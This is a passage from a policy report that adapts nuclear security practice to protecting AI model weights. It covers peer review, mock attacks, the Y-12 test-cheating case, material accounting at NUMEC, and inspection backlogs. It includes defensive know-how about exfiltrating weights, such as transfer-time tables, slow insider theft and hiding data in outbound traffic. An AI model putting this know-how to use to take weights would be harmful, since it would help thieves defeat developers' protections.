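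Computer security is an obvious gap. Lackner points out that the 2011 text uses the term "cyber attack" in just two places, and only for systems involved in physical protection, safety and accounting for material. She would add it throughout the text, since a separate chapter might make it look optional. NTI agrees, and its 2026 paper proposes several other changes:

- Countries or sites should have formal programmes against insiders, with regular reviews.
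- Regulators should monitor threats continuously, tell operators about changes and check how they respond.
- A unit that does not run the defences should manage the tests of them, and mock attackers should try to defeat the whole system.
- Governments should keep weapons-usable material at as few sites as possible.
- Regulators and operators should include judgements about security performance in their annual reports, without details that would help an attacker.

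All of these would suit model weights. The proposal to reduce the number of sites that hold copies is probably the cheapest to apply, because it would leave fewer data centres to defend and inspect.

Both papers also propose adding the first mention of peer review to the recommendations. But NTI's proposed wording is only that advisory missions "can provide States with valuable feedback", and Lackner's is almost identical. Although both papers support peer review, neither proposes making it compulsory, presumably because governments would refuse.

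### What candour is worth

Peer review gives a country access to people who have solved the same problems elsewhere. An experienced foreign regulator may notice a gap that local officials have stopped seeing. A small country can also consult specialists in nuclear law, guard forces and computer security whom it could not afford to employ year-round. Since the review team cannot fine anyone or close a site, officials have less reason to hide their difficulties.

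Because review teams have no power over the governments they advise, a government can also ignore their advice, refuse another visit and keep the review secret. A country with something to hide does not have to invite a team. Peer review is therefore likely to be most useful to organisations that already want to improve, so it can usefully supplement inspection but should not replace it.

American nuclear operators have attached consequences to peer review. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other plants to evaluate each plant's safety about every two years. The ratings are not public, but chief executives across the industry see them, so an operator with poor results has to explain them to people who understand what went wrong. The plants' insurer also considers the ratings when it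 sets premiums.

These companies had an unusually strong reason to help each other, because another serious accident could have led to restrictions on all of them. Many were also regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. AI developers compete for customers, researchers and investors, so a developer might benefit from a rival's embarrassment and would hesitate to let the rival's engineers inside.

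### A peer review for model weights

A developers' peer review would therefore need a neutral organisation to run it and reviewers who did not work for direct competitors. The reviewers could come from cloud companies, banks, national laboratories and universities, with a ban on joining a rival for a year afterwards. Like an IPPAS host, the developer under review could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest, but it should have to explain each objection to the organiser. Otherwise, it could keep rejecting reviewers until it got a lenient team.

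The reviewers would also need an agreed text to judge the developer against. IPPAS teams have the Convention and the 2011 recommendations, whereas AI security has RAND's levels and several drafts that no government has adopted. Every review should cover the computer systems that hold the weights, since a developer allowed to choose its own modules might choose physical security instead. Three years would be too long to wait for a follow-up. Six months would be more reasonable, with an earlier check on any fault that could let someone copy a whole model.

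The detailed report could stay confidential if the developer published the date of the review, its scope, the number of recommendations and how many remained open. Customers and insurers could then put some pressure on a developer that left most recommendations open for a year. The organiser should also agree with the developer before the review to tell the government about any sign that someone had already stolen weights. This might make engineers slightly less candid, but the same thief could be targeting other developers.

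Governments would find it harder to review each other, because most have no rules on weight security for a team to examine. Once they have rules, reviewers could study the regulator's powers, staffing and methods, and visit one developer to see how these work in practice. Choosing reviewers would be more delicate than in nuclear security, where Russians and Americans have served on the same team, because a foreign expert on weight security might report to an intelligence service that wants the weights. Hosts would probably accept only experts from close allies, and even they should work without access to the weights or to a full description of the defences.

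Civil aviation has a stronger system, which Nilsson and colleagues recommend studying. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited its member states' aviation security since 2002 under a programme they agreed to make mandatory. It alerts other members to serious unresolved faults. Governments could require similar audits of countries that want to host copies of advanced AI models. A country could refuse the audit, but developers would then have to keep their weights elsewhere.

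## Testing defences with mock attacks

Peer reviewers rely mainly on documents and interviews, which rarely show whether a site's guards would stop a real thief. So nuclear regulators also arrange mock attacks, in which trained people try to reach a target while the guards try to stop them. Planners compare the time the thief still needs to finish with the time the guards need to arrive. The same comparison works for a thief copying model weights over a network, but not for some other ways of stealing them.

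### Why an alarm can come too late

*Foundations of Physical Protection Systems* (2014), a course from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides a site's defences into detection, delay and response. Sensors detect the intruder, walls and locks slow the intruder down, and guards respond. An alarm helps only if, after it goes off, the remaining barriers delay the intruder for longer than the guards take to respond.

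Suppose a thief has to climb a fence, break through a door and open a vault. The thief needs another 12 minutes to finish when the fence alarm goes off, nine at the door alarm and three at the vault alarm. If the guards take seven minutes to arrive, either of the first two alarms gives them enough time, but the third comes too late. The door is therefore what the Sandia course calls the critical detection point, the last alarm that leaves the guards enough time.

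A barrier therefore adds useful delay only if the thief reaches it after an alarm. A taller fence would not help if its sensor went off only after the thief had climbed over. A vault that took five minutes longer to open would help a great deal, because eight minutes would then remain after the vault alarm.

*Requirements for a State's Physical Protection Regime* (2011), a workbook on the IAEA's recommendations, counts an intruder as detected only once someone has assessed what set off the alarm. If a sensor reacts to 90 per cent of intruders and the operator correctly recognises 70 per cent of those alarms, the site detects only 63 per cent of intruders. A more sensitive sensor may not help, because operators who keep seeing alarms caused by animals may start to dismiss real ones.

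### Calculating a site's effectiveness

The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one alarm brings the guards in time. If the sensors fail independently of each other, it is:

> Probability of interruption = 1 − (miss rate of first sensor × miss rate of second sensor × …)

The calculation includes only sensors up to the critical detection point. The guards also have to win when they arrive. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that they capture or kill the attackers, or make them flee. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the whole defence works:

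> System effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

If the fence sensor in the example detects the thief with probability 0.5, the door sensor with 0.6 and the vault sensor with 0.7, their miss rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The vault alarm comes too late, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.80. It would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.94 if all three alarms came in time. If the guards win nine fights out of ten, the system's effectiveness is 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72, so 28% of attacks would succeed even though the vault has a good sensor.

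Analysts repeat the calculation for every path to the target, since a competent thief will look for the weakest one. They also have to check whether the sensors are independent. A corrupt employee who can switch off all three sensors reduces the probability of interruption to zero, however well each one did in its own test.

Establishing the individual probabilities takes many tests. According to the Sandia course, a sensor must detect 29 test intruders in a row before its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it detects at least 90 per cent of intruders. The same confidence in a detection rate of at least 95 per cent requires 59 detections in a row. Nobody can stage a full mock attack that often, so sites test sensors, doors and guards separately and use larger exercises to see whether they work together.

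### The NRC's force-on-force programme

The American Nuclear Society article *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* dates the NRC's mock attacks to 1991. The agency suspended them after the attacks of September 2001 and started a redesigned programme in 2004. In 2005 Congress required an evaluation with a force-on-force exercise at least once every three years, and told the NRC to limit any conflict of interest that could affect the result.

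NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first toured the site and talked through possible attacks with its staff over a model of the plant. Serving members of US Special Operations Command then helped the inspectors write scenarios aimed at suspected weaknesses. On a later visit, a mock adversary force carried out the attacks, using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire and explosives. The site kept its normal guard force on duty in case of a real attack and used a second guard force for the exercise.

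At a power station, the mock attackers try to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. At the two American fuel plants that hold Category I material, the NRC also tests whether attackers could steal it. Those exercises most closely resemble a theft of model weights, but only one of the 18 inspections in 2025 was at a fuel plant.

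| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their protective strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it first | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards failed to carry out their strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A fault in the exercise made the outcome impossible to judge | 0 |

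Bad weather stopped two more exercises, and a lapse in government funding stopped another. Since 2018, between zero and two exercises have been ineffective each year.

These are good results for the industry as a whole, especially as the inspectors aim at suspected weaknesses. They are much weaker evidence about any one site, because a site that would lose three attacks in ten still has a 49 per cent chance of winning two exercises in a row. The exercises are more useful for finding specific faults. NRC staff say the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans, and give the example of guards who needed to move and identify targets better to avoid shooting each other.

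The mock attackers also leave most computer security to other inspectors, who made 41 of the 61 security findings at power stations in 2025. A regulator of AI model weights would have to make hacking central to its exercises.

### Advance notice and artificial rules

Guards at a power station know roughly when the mock attack will come. The two visits are two weeks apart, and from 2027 the gap will be three weeks. Between them, the operator can object to parts of a scenario it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat (DBT). The operator also receives the attack plan to prepare the simulations, so the exercise is realistic only if the employees who see the plan keep it from the guards.

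Guards need some notice of a mock assault, because a surprise attack on people with loaded weapons could get someone killed. Smaller tests can still be a surprise. In one test described in the Sandia course, a controller sets off an alarm without notice and observers measure how quickly the guards respond from wherever they are.

Rules and simulations can distort the results of mock attacks. Guards may lose because a pause in the exercise gave the attackers time to regroup, or win because the attackers could not use a method that would have worked in reality. In NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff proposed to stop staging attacks through some "unattended openings", narrow passages across a security boundary, because the simulations were unrealistic and unfair to the guards. Inspectors would examine these routes in other ways. The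 staff also planned to use a scoring method developed by the industry to limit how many of the attacker abilities in the design basis threat a single scenario could combine.

There is a reasonable case for the limit, since people can't learn much from an exercise if they don't believe the attack could happen. But the industry benefits from a low limit, so the NRC should set it itself and record its reasons. It should also tell Congress which tactics it no longer tests, because a thief could still use a tactic that is hard to simulate.

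The mock attackers come from the industry too. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. The NRC's inspectors and the military advisers supervise both teams. The agency considers the teams independent. To limit conflicts of interest, it also supplies standard laser equipment, and until recently it wrote the scenarios itself.

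### The changes of 2026

The NRC ran two exercises per inspection in 2025. Its staff wanted to keep two, because one may end quickly or test only a narrow route, but the commissioners chose one in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Inspectors will also watch an exercise that the operator runs. Operators may now write the scenario for the NRC's exercise, using targets, routes and attacker abilities that the agency selects, and the NRC must approve the finished scenario.

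The commissioners also agreed to describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, after the staff argued that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Losing an exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself, although the operator must still correct the faults it reveals. This weakens enforcement only slightly, because every ineffective exercise since 2018 had led only to a green finding, which in the NRC's system means very low security significance. The public loses more, because there will be no formal outcomes to count in the annual report to Congress.

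The NRC plans to stop running the exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and instead observe a single one run by the operator. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called this a "stage-managed event" like professional wrestling and argued that the conflicts of interest would violate Congress's mandate.

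The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the changes by stressing that the agency keeps the power to review and approve scenarios, and that the wider changes to security inspection use about half the resources needed before. Approval partly answers the objection to operators writing scenarios, but not the objection to operators running the test, because an approved scenario is of little use if the guards learn it in advance. The staff must present a transition plan by June 2028, so the NRC still has time to require independent attackers and referees.

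### The leaked exercise at Y-12

DOE has seen what can happen when the people being tested help plan the test. Its Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons. Live tests there cost $50,000 to $85,000 each in the early 2000s, so staff used computers to simulate attacks and staged only some of them live.

On 26 June 2003 the guards defended Y-12 against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two members of the guard force who took part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. It concluded that the results were "tainted" and that nobody should rely on them.

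The two defenders who had seen the simulated attacks said that this did not affect their actions or their instructions to others. That is hard to accept as a defence of the exercise, because the simulations revealed early signs a guard could use to identify the attack under way. A better reason for caution is that the computer's predictions might have been wrong, but the exercise could no longer settle whether they were, because these two had seen the attacks.

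The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating at the Oak Ridge sites, which include Y-12, going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether to expect a diversion. Guards had parked trucks to use as cover, and managers had replaced weaker guards with better ones. Some guards had removed the batteries from their laser equipment or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline so that it would not register hits.

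Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied leaking information. They said the company trained guards to defend the site's most vulnerable places, which were also the most likely targets of a test, so a colleague could have mistaken ordinary training for a leak. The inspectors found no documents to support or refute the older allegations, but considered the testimony credible. Wackenhut had already begun recording where guards were at a given moment and starting exercises from those positions, which made it harder to bring in extra people.

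The inspector general's office questioned whether one contractor should both plan a test and take part in it, and DOE's nuclear security agency accepted the office's findings. But secrecy remained a problem. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes another leak at Y-12, which happened during an inspection that followed a break-in there.

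DOE's assessment teams now choose from a catalogue of attack scenarios for each site. The site's own analysts write the scenarios, and a federal official approves them. Using a catalogue makes preparation easier, but guards who know what is in it could practise for those scenarios, so the assessors should occasionally use one of their own.

Computer simulation is still useful if staff treat its results as predictions to test. ONR's *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024) reports that a few British operators use it to supplement other methods. Simulation can try many routes and responses with little effort, but its results depend on accurate data about sensors, barriers and guards. Y-12 also shows why AI developers should write down the expected result before a test, so that they can investigate a surprising success as they would a failure.

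### Timing a theft of weights

A limit on connection speed delays a thief who copies weights over a network. Suppose the file is two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second. Copying the whole file would take about 23 days. If the security team cuts the connection after eight hours, the thief has 28.8 gigabytes, or 1.4 per cent of the file. At one gigabyte per second, the thief would have a full copy in 33 minutes.

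| Speed | Time to copy the whole file | Share lost after 10 minutes | Share lost after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 0.3% | 14% |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 3% | All of it |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 30% | All of it |

Under the one per cent limit on lost weights suggested earlier, an eight-hour response would fail even at the slowest speed in the table. The team would have about five and a half hours to respond at one megabyte per second and 20 seconds at one gigabyte per second. No human team can reliably assess an alarm in 20 seconds, so a developer with fast connections would need software that cuts them automatically. The software would have to raise very few false alarms, because engineers would soon want to switch off a system that kept interrupting service to customers.

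The formula for interruption also applies to the theft of model weights. Suppose a developer has one alarm for unusual logins, one for bulk reading of the weights and one for unusual outgoing traffic, with the same detection probabilities as the fence, door and vault. Suppose also that the first two go off well before the transfer starts, and that the team needs ten minutes to respond. On the slowest connection, all three alarms go off early enough for the team to meet the one per cent limit, so the probability of interruption is 0.94. On the fastest, the traffic alarm goes off too late and the probability falls to 0.80. The developer could raise it back to 0.94 by slowing the connection, without buying a better alarm.

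Mock thefts of weights are easier to stage without warning than mock attacks on nuclear sites, because nobody involved carries a gun. An inspector could run one at three in the morning and tell only a few managers. The testers could try to steal a file of random numbers the same size as the weights, so that no real copy is at risk. They could also repeat the test 29 times, perhaps using AI agents as attackers. But stopping one method 29 times would be little evidence that the defences could stop others, so the inspector should vary the route, the speed and the account that the thief uses.

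### Where the analogy fails

A developer may encrypt its weights so that a copy is useless without a secret key. The key can be as small as 32 bytes, which leaves the network almost instantly at any of these speeds, so speed limits can't delay its theft. A thief who had already taken the encrypted file could then decrypt the model, and changing the key afterwards would not protect that copy. The developer therefore has to keep the key in hardware that never releases it, and an inspector's mock attack should include attempts to extract or misuse the key.

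**Removable media.** An employee can carry two terabytes out of a building on a drive in a pocket. The network limit does not prevent this, though a search at the door might find the drive. The nuclear methods work almost unchanged. Testers could try to leave with a drive holding the dummy file, and the critical detection point is the last place where a guard can stop them.

The Sandia course warns that insiders can spread a theft over a long period and test the defences with what look like ordinary mistakes. Someone who took 1.4 per cent of the file at a time would have all of it after about 70 attempts. After stopping one transfer, defenders therefore have to remove the thief's access to every route, or the thief will continue by another.

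If no alarm detects the theft, a speed limit only delays it. A thief copying one megabyte per second would finish on the 24th day. The formula's probabilities come from tests using methods the testers know, so they do not cover a foreign intelligence service using an unknown software flaw. A developer could cap the total data leaving the network that holds the weights, which works even if every alarm fails. But the cap has to leave room for the model's answers to the public, and the inspector would need to find out how much of a model a thief could hide in that traffic.

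## Accounting for material, documents and copies

A developer that caps the data leaving its network has to keep a running total, which is a simple kind of accounting. Nuclear operators keep detailed accounts of their material, and contractors keep registers of Top Secret documents. These records can expose a theft that set off no alarm, but only if something is missing afterwards. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector has to count other things.

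### The material balance

An operator divides its site into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. At regular intervals, usually once a year, it calculates for each area:

> Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left. If staff measure only 114 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for.

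The IAEA expects no difference between the records and the physical inventory in a store where staff can count sealed containers. A plant that processes powders and liquids will almost always have a difference. *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a history by the US Department of Energy, explains that measurements vary, waste carries off small amounts and dust sticks inside ducts and equipment. The difference can also be negative, as at the department's Savannah River Site, which apparently gained 422 kg of uranium-235 over several decades.

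The IAEA judges whether a loss matters by comparing it with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that both figures are about eight times too high, which would lower the one for plutonium to about 1 kg.

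Checking these accounts is routine work. According to the *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain has 67 such areas, whose accounts produced about 500,000 lines of data that year. ONR carried out 20 on-site inspections and asked for improvements after two of them.

### How much can disappear unnoticed

Suppose measurement errors give a plutonium balance a standard error of 3 kg. If nothing is missing, about two thirds of results will fall between −3 kg and +3 kg. The operator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so it investigates any result above 1.645 standard errors, or 4.9 kg.

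A real loss of 4.9 kg would trigger an investigation only half the time, because the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95 per cent sure of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

> Smallest loss detected with 95% probability = (1.645 + 1.645) × 3 kg = 9.9 kg

That is more than the 8 kg in one significant quantity. A thief who took exactly 8 kg would have about a 15 per cent chance of escaping notice. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, gives the usual alarm level as two to three standard errors. At three standard errors, false alarms would be very rare, but a loss would have to reach about 14 kg to be detected reliably.

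The problem is worse at large plants, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material processed. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 estimate for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With a measurement error of 1 per cent and one material balance a year, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

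Investigating a discrepancy can also be slow and expensive. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai, also in Japan, had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, which its operator blamed on dust stuck in the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and two years later announced that the figure was below 10 kg. At Sellafield, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. The first warning came from the accounts, ahead of the plant's safety instruments, but a thief would have had time to escape by then.

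### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, from uranium owned by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. In 1965 the AEC noticed a shortage and sent a team to draw up a balance for the plant's whole history. The Division of Nuclear Materials Management (1966), the AEC office responsible, reported these figures:

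| | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Received since 1957 | 14,693 kg |
| Shipped | 13,993 kg |
| Still at the plant | 522 kg |
| Lost | 178 kg |
| Loss the team could explain | 84.2 kg |
| Loss it could not explain | 93.8 kg |

The team attributed 58 kg to liquid waste and 16 kg to gas from the chimney. It allowed another 5 kg for dust on laundry and shoes, based on experience at the Y-12 weapons plant because NUMEC had no data of its own. The unexplained remainder was nearly four significant quantities.

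The accounts could not show when or where this uranium had disappeared. NUMEC's records of movements inside the plant were "incomplete and inadequate". The company generally recorded losses only when it closed a contract, and then entered the amount it had estimated in its bid. The team found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out.

Better measurements might not have settled the matter either. The IAEA now expects a uranium fuel plant to achieve a standard error of about 0.3 per cent. NUMEC's error was probably larger, but even 0.3 per cent of all the uranium it received would be 44 kg. A gap of 93.8 kg would therefore justify an investigation without proving a theft.

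The AEC's system also relied on trust. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* reports that officials told the commissioners in February 1966 that the system was "based upon a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal deliberate diversion. *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980) found that in October 1964 the AEC had stopped applying its security requirements to unclassified material if the company holding it was liable for losses. A 1966 inspection indicated that NUMEC still met the old requirements. Liability is a poor substitute for security, because paying for missing uranium, as NUMEC did, does not recover it.

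Suspicion fell on Israel. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had close ties to the country. The FBI interviewed Shapiro in June 1966 but did not ask about the missing uranium. Mattson describes evidence that the CIA later found, near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona, highly enriched uranium of a kind that the United States made only for naval fuel and that NUMEC had processed. In 1980 a former employee said he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck in 1965.

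In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014), Gilinsky and Mattson say the evidence persuaded them that it did. Shapiro and the Israeli government denied the theft, and Valley News Dispatch reports that numerous government investigations found no proof. GAO's secret 1978 review did not resolve the question either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010).

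The size of Apollo's gap is weaker evidence of theft than it looks, because other plants had similar or larger gaps. The Department of Energy's history lists a total difference of 345 kg over Apollo's life, the largest of any American commercial plant, but Nuclear Fuels Services had 325 kg and Y-12 had 1,017 kg. The strongest evidence of theft came from the reported samples and the witness, not from the accounts. An inspector of model weights should likewise combine any count with other evidence, such as intelligence about what a foreign state has obtained.

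### Registers of Top Secret documents

A document is easier to account for than uranium powder because staff can count it exactly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor with Top Secret documents normally has to:

- appoint control officials to receive and send them and keep the records
- give every document a serial number and every copy a copy number
- record a document when it is finished, leaves the site or is more than 180 days old
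- get a receipt whenever one changes hands, even inside the company
- count them all once a year
- have two authorised people destroy any it no longer needs, and keep the destruction record for two years.

Suppose the register lists 12 copies of a report. Receipts show that three went to another company, and destruction records cover two more, so seven should remain. If an inspector finds only six and copy 5 is missing, the last receipt for that copy shows who had it.

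This system could never detect someone who photographed a page and put it back, and computers made that weakness much worse. The annual count still covers electronic files, but a contractor sensibly does not have to number each Top Secret file on an approved classified system, because a computer may make temporary copies and backups whenever someone opens a file, and nobody could number them all. However, a count of unnumbered files shows only that the contractor still has the information. Edward Snowden, for example, could copy secret files without leaving a gap in any register.

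Copy numbers also help investigators trace leaks. If a numbered document turns up in the wrong hands, they know whose copy it was. A developer could similarly mark each copy of its weights with a different set of tiny, harmless changes, although a thief might be able to remove them by training the model further.

### Why a copied file leaves the accounts in balance

Suppose a developer has five copies of a model, makes two more and deletes one. Six should remain, and the inspector finds six. If an engineer has also sent a copy to a server abroad, the inspector still finds six, and the balance (copies expected minus copies found) is still zero. More accurate counting would not reveal the extra copy, because none of the six is missing. Comparing each file with the original would not reveal it either, because copying a file does not change it.

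An extra copy is more informative than a missing one, because an intruder may gather the weights on a little-used machine before sending them out. An inspector would then find seven copies instead of the expected six. Inspectors of weights should therefore worry more about extra copies than missing ones, whereas nuclear inspectors worry mainly about missing material.

### What an inspector can still count

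| What the inspector counts | What a mismatch could mean | What could still be wrong if the count matches |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised copies | Someone forgot a copy or prepared one for theft | A copy has already left |
| Storage devices | A drive holding weights has left the building | Someone copied the weights over the network or onto a private drive |
| Decryption keys | Someone can read an encrypted copy without permission | A thief took the weights after decryption |
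| Access events | A person or program read the weights without approval | Someone misused an approved job or altered the log |
| Outbound data | Weights may be leaving the network | A slow theft is hidden in normal traffic |

The inspector should search for copies of the weights independently instead of only checking the developer's list of authorised copies. At the Apollo uranium plant, the Atomic Energy Commission's team took about 99 per cent of its stock figure from the data of the operator, NUMEC, though it did reweigh a sample. If the search covers backups and old checkpoints and finds no unlisted copies, the developer probably knows which machines it has to protect.

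**Storage devices.** Drives are physical objects that can be counted, so the number found should equal the number recorded. Staff at Los Alamos could discover in 2000 that two hard drives were missing for this reason. The inspector should match serial numbers against purchase and destruction records, including those for broken drives. Any drive that can't be accounted for should count as a possible theft of the whole model, unless it was encrypted and the key is safe.

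Checking a sample of drives works much less well than checking a sample of nuclear containers. The IAEA estimates how many items to check with this formula:

> Sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of items a thief would have to take. If a store has 10,000 cans with 0.4 kg of plutonium in each, a thief needs to take 20 cans to get a significant quantity. An inspector who checks 1,088 cans has a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those 20. But a single drive can hold a whole model, so D is one, and an inspector would have to check 9,000 of 10,000 drives to have the same chance. The developer can make inspection manageable by keeping the weights on a small, separate group of drives and letting the inspector check every one.

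A decryption key is a file, like the model weights it protects, so counting keys cannot show that nobody has copied one. If the key stays inside hardware that never releases it, the inspector can count the devices and the number of times they used the key. For example, if servers loaded the model 400 times in a month, using the key once each time, but the devices recorded 403 uses, the developer has to explain the other three. If the counts match and the hardware resists tampering, the inspector can conclude that an encrypted copy is probably useless to a thief.

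**Access events.** Every time a person or program reads the weights, the log should show an approved reason. The inspector can compare the logged reads with the list of approvals and investigate any mismatch. A thief with an administrator's password might delete the entry, so a separate team should keep the log where the administrators of the weights cannot change it. The inspector can stage mock thefts to check that the log records every attempt. A complete log with no unexplained entries is good evidence that nobody used the monitored routes without approval. The developer should keep the log for several years, because Google found Linwei Ding's main theft only by searching his past activity.

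Accounting for **outbound data** comes closest to a material balance. The inspector takes all the data that left the network and subtracts what the developer can explain, such as answers to customers and software updates. Computers can count the total exactly, which isn't possible with uranium powder, but the developer has to estimate how much of the data was legitimate.

Suppose a developer sends out 50 terabytes a day and can explain the total with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 0.5 terabytes. By the same calculation as for plutonium, it would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft in a single day only if the thief took at least about 1.6 terabytes. If a thief took a two-terabyte model evenly over ten days, the chance of an alarm on any one day would be about 11 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on a day without theft. Adding up the daily differences between actual and expected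 traffic would help, unless the developer's estimates of expected traffic were consistently too high.

If the network holding the weights sent out only one terabyte a day, an inspector could detect a loss of 33 gigabytes, less than 2 per cent of the model, with the same percentage error. A speed limit would give the developer more time to notice a theft, but separating the weights from other traffic would make the theft easier to see. On a busy public network, an inspector who finds no unexplained surplus of outgoing data can rule out little more than a fast, careless theft.

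## How often to inspect and with how many inspectors

Counting copies, drives and log entries takes time, and DCSA does not have enough inspectors even for its ordinary reviews. A regulator of model weights would have only a few developers to inspect, but it would have to visit them far more often than DCSA visits a contractor because developers change their systems every week.

### How far DCSA has fallen behind

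Department of Defense policy calls for a security review every 12 months at facilities that may store classified material or that operate under an agreement to limit foreign influence, and every 18 months at the rest. Under that policy, 9,611 of the 12,519 cleared facilities were due for a review in fiscal year 2023. DCSA completed 3,618, or 38 per cent of the number due, according to figures it gave GAO.

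| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Field staff | All industrial security staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | 400 | $109.4 million |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | 412 | $103.7 million |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | 394 | $102.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | 403 | $139.0 million |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | 479 | $163.2 million |

DCSA blames the pandemic for the low figures in 2021 and 2022, when it monitored facilities remotely instead. In 2025, the number of reviews fell slightly even though staff grew by 19 per cent and spending by 17 per cent. More than half of the 76 extra people went to headquarters, partly for a separate duty to vet companies, and some of the extra money paid for a new computer system. New inspectors probably also needed training before they could lead a review.

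At the 2025 rate, the average facility would wait about 2.7 years between reviews. If a fault appears at a random moment and only a review would reveal it, it lasts for half the interval on average. That is about 16 months at DCSA's actual pace and six months with yearly reviews. Six months is still far too long for model weights, which a thief could copy in under a month even over a slow connection.

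In June 2023 DCSA told its superiors that it had the resources for the required oversight of only 25 to 30 per cent of cleared industry. It proposed three levels of expansion and recommended the largest, which would have added 436 people and made the field staff about two and a half times as large. By September 2025 the under secretary's office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of them. Officials in that office said the request lacked data and a clear link to policy requirements. They were considering longer intervals between reviews, or giving more of the work to the military departments.

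Longer intervals between inspections would bring DCSA closer to its target without more inspections. That could still be defensible if the department said openly how much risk it was accepting. GAO recommended a plan with specific actions to address the shortage, and the department agreed.

### What a year's delay costs

DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. If this means 1.5 to 2.5 times as many, and the effect compounds, inspectors who would have found two vulnerabilities in an on-time review would find three to five if the review were a year late and between four and 13 if it were two years late.

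The officials did not explain how they compared the facilities, and DCSA does not choose at random which reviews to delay. It tends to defer facilities it considers low-risk, many of which store nothing classified and so have fewer rules to break. This would make the true effect of delay larger than the officials' figure. The figure could also overstate the effect, because a large site has more faults to find however long it waits, and it needs a bigger team, which may be harder to schedule. Reviewers may also search harder at a site nobody has visited for three years. DCSA also had a reason to stress the harm from delay, because it was asking for more staff.

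The direction of the effect is believable, since participants in ten of GAO's 12 focus groups of DCSA field staff said that long gaps increase the risk of vulnerabilities and rule violations. But the multiplier isn't reliable enough to calculate how many inspectors AI developers need. DCSA could measure the effect properly by randomly choosing, from a few hundred similar facilities, which to review on time and which to leave for another year. It already postpones thousands of reviews, so the experiment need not make security worse.

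### Choosing whom to inspect first

DCSA's Safeguard tool combines 17 risk indicators into a score for each facility, which helps managers decide which reviews to do first. DCSA's guidance for 2024 lists several reasons for concern, including technology that foreign adversaries are targeting, a facility under foreign influence that has gone more than 18 months without a review, and a Secret facility that has gone more than three years without one.

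This is a sensible approach when there are too few inspectors, but a score depends on the records behind it, and the facilities that have waited longest for an inspection have the oldest records. Field staff also told GAO that they had poor tools for spotting trends in their own regions, where the risks can differ from the national pattern. The Mid-Atlantic region, for example, has about 45 per cent of the facilities under foreign influence. A company that can guess its score may relax its security if the score is low, so a regulator should choose some facilities to inspect at random.

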